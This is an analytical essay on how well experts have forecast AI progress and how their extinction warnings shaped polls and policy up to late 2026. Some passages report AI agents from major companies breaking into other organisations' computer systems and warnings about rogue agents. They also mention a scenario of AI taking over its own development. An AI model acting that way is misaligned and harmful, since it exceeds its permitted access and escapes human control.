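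A strict reader could still object that the September result may not have been unaided, because Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company denied that its researchers or agents had seen their work before it was public, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped to improve its models. If the objection is right, the first unaided solution might come months later, but the survey's 50% date was 24 years away.

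Outsiders didn't know the companies' plans, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." He had far better information than the survey's respondents, and the event was only days away.

One task achieved before its 50% date doesn't prove that a set of forecasts was bad. If respondents judged these dates well, about half the tasks should be achieved before them. None of the nine dates in the table has passed, so it can't show whether any task came late.

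In the 2016 survey, respondents gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within about six years, and of assembling any LEGO set within about eight. No robot could do either task by the predicted date. In 2023, respondents still expected AI to take up to ten more years to fold laundry that well. The 2016 respondents underestimated progress on school essays, which they expected AI to write well by 2026 but chatbots were already writing in 2023.

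In these examples, researchers were too hopeful about physical work and too cautious about intellectual work. They also got the order wrong. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, they expected AI to solve the great mathematical problems last, ten years after it could wire a house.

### Dates and predictions from interviews

Martin Ford asked his 23 interviewees in *Architects of Intelligence* for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen answered, 16 of them on condition that he didn't attach their names to their answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. The mean was 2099 and the median was 2093.

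None of these dates has arrived, so none of the predictions has been proved wrong. The median falls between the 2016 ESPAI's estimates of 2061 for machines that could do every task and 2138 for machines that could do every occupation. Ford's famous interviewees were therefore not obviously more excited about AI than ordinary researchers, though critics of celebrity interviews might expect them to be. However, 18 people chosen by one author are not enough to settle whether the two groups differ.

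Some of the best-known predictions from interviews and speeches gave dates that were much too early. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so it's unclear whether the mistake was his or the reporter's.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025, the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His critics can reply that following his advice literally in 2016 would have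 contributed to a shortage of doctors.

Company heads have a financial reason to overpromise. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, and in 2020 it had none. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but didn't say whose code he meant. Six months later this wasn't true of the software industry as a whole, although Amodei said it was true of many teams at Anthropic.

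Experts have also underestimated AI progress. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, but it took only 19. In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that a language model trained on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering questions about this. LeCun's wider argument was that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. The slow progress of household robots gives that argument some support, so it is a little unfair to judge him only on the table example.

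These examples show that eminent people can be badly wrong in either direction, but they can't show how often this happens, because people mainly remember predictions that turn out to be striking or absurd.

### How forecasting panels have scored

Panels avoid this problem by writing down every question before anyone knows the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, whose answers are now known. Four of the 38 were about AI progress, three on language models' test scores and one on when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

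AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Underestimating progress on all four questions is more worrying, although the questions are related and one unexpected advance in AI could have caused several of the misses.

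The specialists, who were also more worried about extinction, did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect faster progress in their own fields than outsiders do, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

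The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The institute also found no clear link between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of existential risk.

A later set of forecasts did better on AI benchmarks. The website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress during 2025, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed 421 of their responses. Most of these respondents had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. They were far more worried than ESPAI's respondents. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought it had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome.

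| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

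The FrontierMath forecast was easier to make than it seems. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after that, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Forecasters did less well on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Even people who know AI well and correctly predict a test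 score can misjudge how customers and voters will react, and estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how people react.

### When experts now expect advanced AI

Current forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they describe different events.

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the LEAP panel, April and May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
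| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same event | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

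The panel's dates need adjusting before they can be compared with the others, because they are conditional on the event happening this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). The Forecasting Research Institute reports conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median date is probably in the late 2050s.

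Some of the gap comes from the panel's other requirements. A powerful system wouldn't count if a company kept it to itself, if it cost ten times as much as a person, or if the panelists didn't recognise it. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because beating the top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating a good professional at most office work. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the panel's median is probably decades too late.

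The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn, and at least one of its short-term forecasts already looked too low. Panelists predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

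The AI Futures Project has revised its views more often. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year normally falls before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities, but many readers took the title as a firm prediction.

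Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed it described (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that their expected dates for AGI moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something new, though critics may see these changes as a sign that the forecasts are unreliable.

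The latest change relies heavily on one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. However, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

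The 2025 forecasting survey doesn't show which group deserves more trust. Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project ranked 10th and 16th out of 413, but the project named only staff who had agreed to share their results. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Evidently, people who agree about next year's test scores can still differ on what those scores mean for the following decade.

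### Hits, misses and vague predictions

Surveys and panels leave a record that others can check in full. An expert who gives many interviews leaves scattered remarks, and people can choose among them afterwards. Suppose she makes ten unrelated predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the chance that at least one fails is almost 100%. Both her admirers and her critics will therefore almost always find a prediction that supports their opinion of her.

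Vague wording also makes predictions hard to check. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. If AI in 2030 can do most office jobs but can't fix a sink, all three could claim to have been right, and their critics could say they were wrong. A prediction that something "could" happen is even harder to check, because no outcome would prove it wrong.

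Written questions are clearer, but their outcomes can still be open to dispute. Someone could defend ESPAI's laundry forecast by arguing that the task was feasible in 2022 and no rich laboratory had tried it. Lifland and Kokotajlo had to make similar judgements about their own scenario, which described AI agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs in 2025. They didn't think there had been especially much of this. They still judged the prediction right in spirit because people were using agents more independently, though a stricter marker might have disagreed.

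Interviews make it easier than anonymous surveys to follow one person's forecasts over the years, because they usually name the expert. An anonymous survey's average can change because a new group responded, even if no individual has changed her mind. Predictions with dates are also easier to check than loose remarks. Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since.

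Interviewers could get much of the same benefit by asking for a date, a probability and a description of what would count as success, and then asking the same people again later. Ford could start with the 18 who gave him dates in 2018. If most of them now named a year before 2050, readers would learn how far events since 2018 had changed each expert's forecast, including those of any who still gave a date in the next century.

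## Effects on public belief and on policy

Expert warnings about AI may change public opinion, government policy, both or neither. In an experiment, researchers show a warning to a randomly chosen group and compare its answers with those of people who didn't see it. This can show that the warning changed people's answers, but researchers usually measure the effect only a few minutes later. Repeated polls can show that opinion has changed over months or years, but not why. Speeches, hearings and official reports show which experts politicians quoted. Those experts did not always persuade them, because a politician who has already made a decision may look for an expert to justify it.

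### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second study. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about harms AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

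Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how far the ratings of people who had read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's.

| What participants rated | February study | May study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
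| The same, on a scale of 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An effect of 0.28 is the average change if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. That is modest, but it came from reading five headlines. The team had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with so many tests, some results will look like real effects by chance. After the team corrected for this, only the effects of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were clearly more than chance.

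Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The drop of 0.42 in the May study came closest to supporting it, but the larger June study found no such drop. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. The complaint therefore seems to be wrong about ordinary readers, but it could still be right about institutions such as regulators, which have limited money to spend on both kinds of harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

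Participants answered immediately after reading, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted a week. The study also compared topics rather than sources, so it can't show whether readers were responding to experts' authority or just to the idea of extinction.

Worry is also different from willingness to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want more public involvement in AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. An expert's warning might therefore raise someone's estimate of the danger without making them more likely to write to a politician.

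### A survey figure or a named expert

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which some people see a survey figure, such as ESPAI's median of 5%, and others see a warning from a named expert, such as Hubinger's.

In April 2023, YouGov by accident ran a rough test of whether hearing about technology leaders' warnings changes public concern about AI. Its first poll told people that technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and mentioned their fears of profound risks. It then asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. A critic argued in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* that this wording probably biased the answers. YouGov repeated the poll without mentioning the letter and let people answer that AI ending the human race was impossible. In both versions, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

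So being told about the letter seems to have made little difference. But YouGov changed several things at once and didn't assign people to the two versions at random. Many people in the second poll had probably heard about the letter on the news anyway.

Researchers have tested how survey figures affect the public much more thoroughly for climate change than for AI. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden and colleagues (2015) told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. People's estimates of how many scientists agreed rose by about 13 points. The team argued that this correction is a "gateway" because people who learn that scientists agree become slightly more likely to believe in climate change, worry about it and support action. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, reanalysed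 the data and objected that people who saw the message ended up with much the same beliefs and policy views as those who didn't.

A larger experiment gave both sides some support. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It changed what people thought scientists believed by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), but it changed their own beliefs about climate change by at most 0.10 and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

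A similar message about AI would probably be weaker still, since AI researchers are nowhere near 97% agreement on catastrophe. It might even reassure people who have read that AI developers expect AI to kill everyone, because the median researcher in a large survey put the chance at 5%. The same number may horrify someone who had never thought about the subject.

Researchers could settle much of this with an inexpensive experiment. They could show one group ESPAI's figure, another Hubinger's post and a third nothing, then question all three again a month later. They would need roughly 1,600 people per group, or 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups when about half the people in each are worried. Hoes and Gilardi's June study was that size.

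### Worry about extinction since 2023

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare and that most surveys give only a snapshot. On extinction, the main exception is YouGov, which has repeatedly asked whether people are concerned that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in a much smaller YouGov sample that November, and 36% in a late 2024 poll reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov then found 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025, and 45% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

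Each recent poll surveyed about 1,100 people, so the margin of error on a change between two of them is five to six points. The rise from 36% to 45% is therefore probably real, but the rise from 43% to 45% could easily be due to chance.

After three years, the figure had returned to its starting level. In that time, hundreds of experts had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, AI Impacts had published its largest survey, and newspapers had quoted both many times. These warnings may have had little effect, or they may have alarmed people while everyday use of chatbots calmed them. The first poll is also an awkward baseline because it came just after the pause letter, when worry may have been unusually high.

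Much of the public's worry may not be specific to AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% of respondents were concerned. They were probably expressing a general unease, and may not have heard any expert's argument about AI.

The overall figure also doesn't show a growing political split. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the shares are now 61% and 44%. If experts' warnings caused the change, they affected only liberals, who may trust scientists more. People may instead have been following their party, since a Republican president was supporting rapid AI development and his opponents were criticising him for it.

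### Polls before and after September 2026

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 led to a burst of polling. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll for Politico on 13–15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who called it almost certain. In October 2025, 53% of Americans had told YouGov that this was at least somewhat likely.

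The evidence does not show that the resignation raised the figure by ten points. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance might well call it a moderate risk but wouldn't call it likely. In a poll that the magazine The Argument published in June 2026, only about a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Quinnipiac University Poll, reported that 73% of respondents in late September were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", 28 points more than in YouGov's spring poll. But a threat to survival is a weaker claim than the end of the human race, which YouGov asked about, and "potentially" weakens it further. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares were about 54% for YouGov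 and 74% for Quinnipiac, so the "not sure" answers account for about eight points of the gap.

Two questions that pollsters had also asked in the spring are a better guide to how opinion changed. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in early October it found the same share among registered voters. The May figures seem to exclude people who said they didn't know. Excluding them in October too would raise that figure to 76%, so the real increase was probably between zero and five points. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

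Opinion changed much more within each party than overall. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. By October the shares were 82% and 59%, so the gap had grown from nine points to 23. Warnings that moved everyone in the same direction couldn't have caused these opposite shifts by themselves.

Neither of the repeated questions was about extinction, so fear of it may have risen more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern based on a poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain after a week of warnings.

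Question wording can affect poll results as much as any event. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Pollster and dates | People asked | What they could choose | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
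| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down (43%) or stop (12%) | 55% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down (47%) or stop (30%) until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | 77% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
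| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

Two and a half times as many people chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll as in CBS's, though the polls were only about a week apart. Quinnipiac's wording gave a reason for stopping and implied that work could start again later, which makes the choice sound much less extreme. Based on its own poll, however, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* said in its headline that Americans wanted to slow development "but not stop it".

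The AP-NORC figure comes from a panel that researchers recruited by random selection, which is generally more reliable than one that people sign up for. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. The parties seem to disagree more about how fast AI should develop than about whether people should stay in charge of it.

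### What else happened that autumn

Even a clear rise in worry after 8 September wouldn't show that Coxon caused it, because people polled that week could have been reacting to other events. Hendrix recounts that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computer systems over several months. Company leaders were calling for slower development, the president was rejecting the idea, and an election campaign was under way. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

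People had also grown more worried about work well before September. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose by 13 points. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) linked young people's rising concern about AI to jobs.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, shows how someone can combine these fears. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then mentioned *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". He would count towards the 64% if he thought AI was developing too fast, but he mentioned no expert, letter or survey. A poll that asked people to explain in their own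 words what had made them worried would be far more useful here than another percentage.

In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, since a person may believe an executive who says his product is dangerous and trust him less for continuing to build it.

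The public and the experts may also fear different things. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, the risk Coxon and Hubinger had mainly been warning about.

### Whom politicians quoted in 2023

Readers can often check whose words a politician used. When Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal described as his own biggest nightmare, and Altman replied about jobs.

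One person's words had put extinction on the Senate record. A survey figure couldn't have done so in the same way, because a person can be asked to explain what they meant. But within seconds Blumenthal reinterpreted the statement as a different warning. Altman went on to recommend a new agency to license the most capable AI models, which the Congress sitting at the time didn't create.

In Britain, private conversations seem to have come before public statements. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office said they had discussed risks including "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. When he explained his thinking in a speech that October, he quoted the statement and attributed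 it to hundreds of leading experts, but added that some experts thought such a catastrophe would never happen.

The statement gave Sunak a quotable sentence, but it can't have started his interest, because the government had already promised £100 million in April for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Safety Institute. The three executives he met in May also signed the statement, so the meeting and the statement were not fully independent sources of opinion.

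Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament in September 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, notes how surprising it was that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and her speech within a few months. It also describes the reaction from the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm.

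When Blumenthal, Sunak and von der Leyen raised extinction, they all quoted people rather than percentages, although AI Impacts had published the results of its 2022 survey the previous summer. A signed one-sentence statement is easier to use in a speech than a survey result because it has famous names attached and no response rate or median for an opponent to dispute.

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, heard the warnings but concluded that fears about threats to human existence were exaggerated and shouldn't distract from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee still thought catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out. Many experts say much the same, so this may have been a fairer summary of expert opinion than Sunak's quotation,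 though the committee used it to argue for different priorities.

### Interviews and surveys in official reports

Some official reports depend on interviews. In March 2024, a small company called Gladstone AI published a report that the US State Department had paid for. Its team had spoken to more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and staff at leading AI companies. Some of the staff privately gave estimates ranging from 4% to 20% for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024.

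The report warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased, and officials could not tell whether the people who gave them were typical of their companies. No incident of that kind occurred that year, as even someone who estimated a 20% chance would have expected. The report proposed a legal limit on the computing power companies could use to train a model, but the government didn't adopt it.

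The UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI polled 348 experts from 68 countries for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months. The body recommended an international scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025.

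In that case a survey number appears in the document behind a decision, but it probably didn't cause the decision. The advisory body had already proposed regular scientific assessments of AI in its interim report of December 2023, months before it polled anyone. The survey probably helped the body's members defend an idea they already liked. Asking about the next 18 months was also much more useful to officials than asking about extinction, because they could expect to still be in office when the answer became clear.

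### From the July letter to the calls for a slowdown

Coxon resigned six weeks after AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, their July 2026 letter to the US government. Four days later, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk made similar calls.

The timing suggests that the resignation mattered, and Amodei's essay might have come later or been milder without it. But the resignation can't have persuaded him to support preparing for a slowdown, because he already did when he signed the July letter. The letter's more than 1,100 signatures were a show of support, not an estimate of risk. They probably made it easier for executives to speak by showing that their own staff wouldn't object.

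President Trump refused within days. He told reporters that "we're leading China in AI" and that "whoever wins AI, wins," and he complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject. He also said the country could have guardrails.

The remarks that Hendrix quotes contain nothing about how likely a catastrophe is. Trump's reason was competition with China, which even a survey with a perfect response rate wouldn't have addressed. Evidence that China would also slow down would have been more likely to change his mind, but it may be hard to find. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

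On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that countries agree that humans must always stay in control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The July letter had described almost the same danger, but the similar wording doesn't prove that the letter influenced him, because many researchers had been discussing that danger for years. Britain also had its own reasons to make the proposal, since it had hosted the first summit and needed an agenda for its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

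### Interests and incidents

A sceptic could argue that expert opinion made very little difference to any of this, because governments act when something goes wrong or when they see an advantage, and then quote whichever experts agree with them. The events of 2026 fit this view well. The break-ins by AI agents gave people a concrete reason to worry. Trump wanted to beat China. The Washington Post, cited by Hendrix, reported that Democrats were using his resistance to regulation against him before the midterm elections. A company that is ahead may also benefit if a slowdown holds back its competitors.

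Even popular fears don't necessarily put pressure on politicians. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as a top issue. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, but politicians can safely ignore a demand that hardly anyone votes on. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a study of opinion on the 2023 statement, similarly warns that people who agree with such a statement may not support specific policies to implement it. Agreement also depends on who is asked. In surveys collected in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates supported the sentence that 70% of American voters had supported a year earlier, in 2023.

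Fiction, as well as expert opinion, can make a president worry about AI. A few months before Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI gave him more to worry about, Bruce Reed, a senior aide, told the Associated Press.

Still, the sceptic's account leaves out how people came to see the incidents as a warning. When an AI model breaks into another company's computers, an official has to decide whether it is an ordinary security failure or an early sign of something much worse. Security specialists and alignment researchers disagreed about this in 2026, and the answer affects whether a government asks for better passwords or slower development. Interests don't fully explain the 2023 summit either. No AI system had yet done anything comparable to the 2026 break-ins, and Sunak could have competed for AI investment without mentioning extinction.

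Testimony from named people seems to have mattered more than survey numbers in nearly all of these cases, mainly by putting a subject on the agenda or giving a politician words to use. Judging how much more would require records of what officials read and discussed in private, such as minutes and briefing papers. These would be especially useful if they showed that an official had changed position after hearing from an expert. A briefing paper that quoted ESPAI's 5%, for example, would show that the survey had more influence than the speeches suggest.
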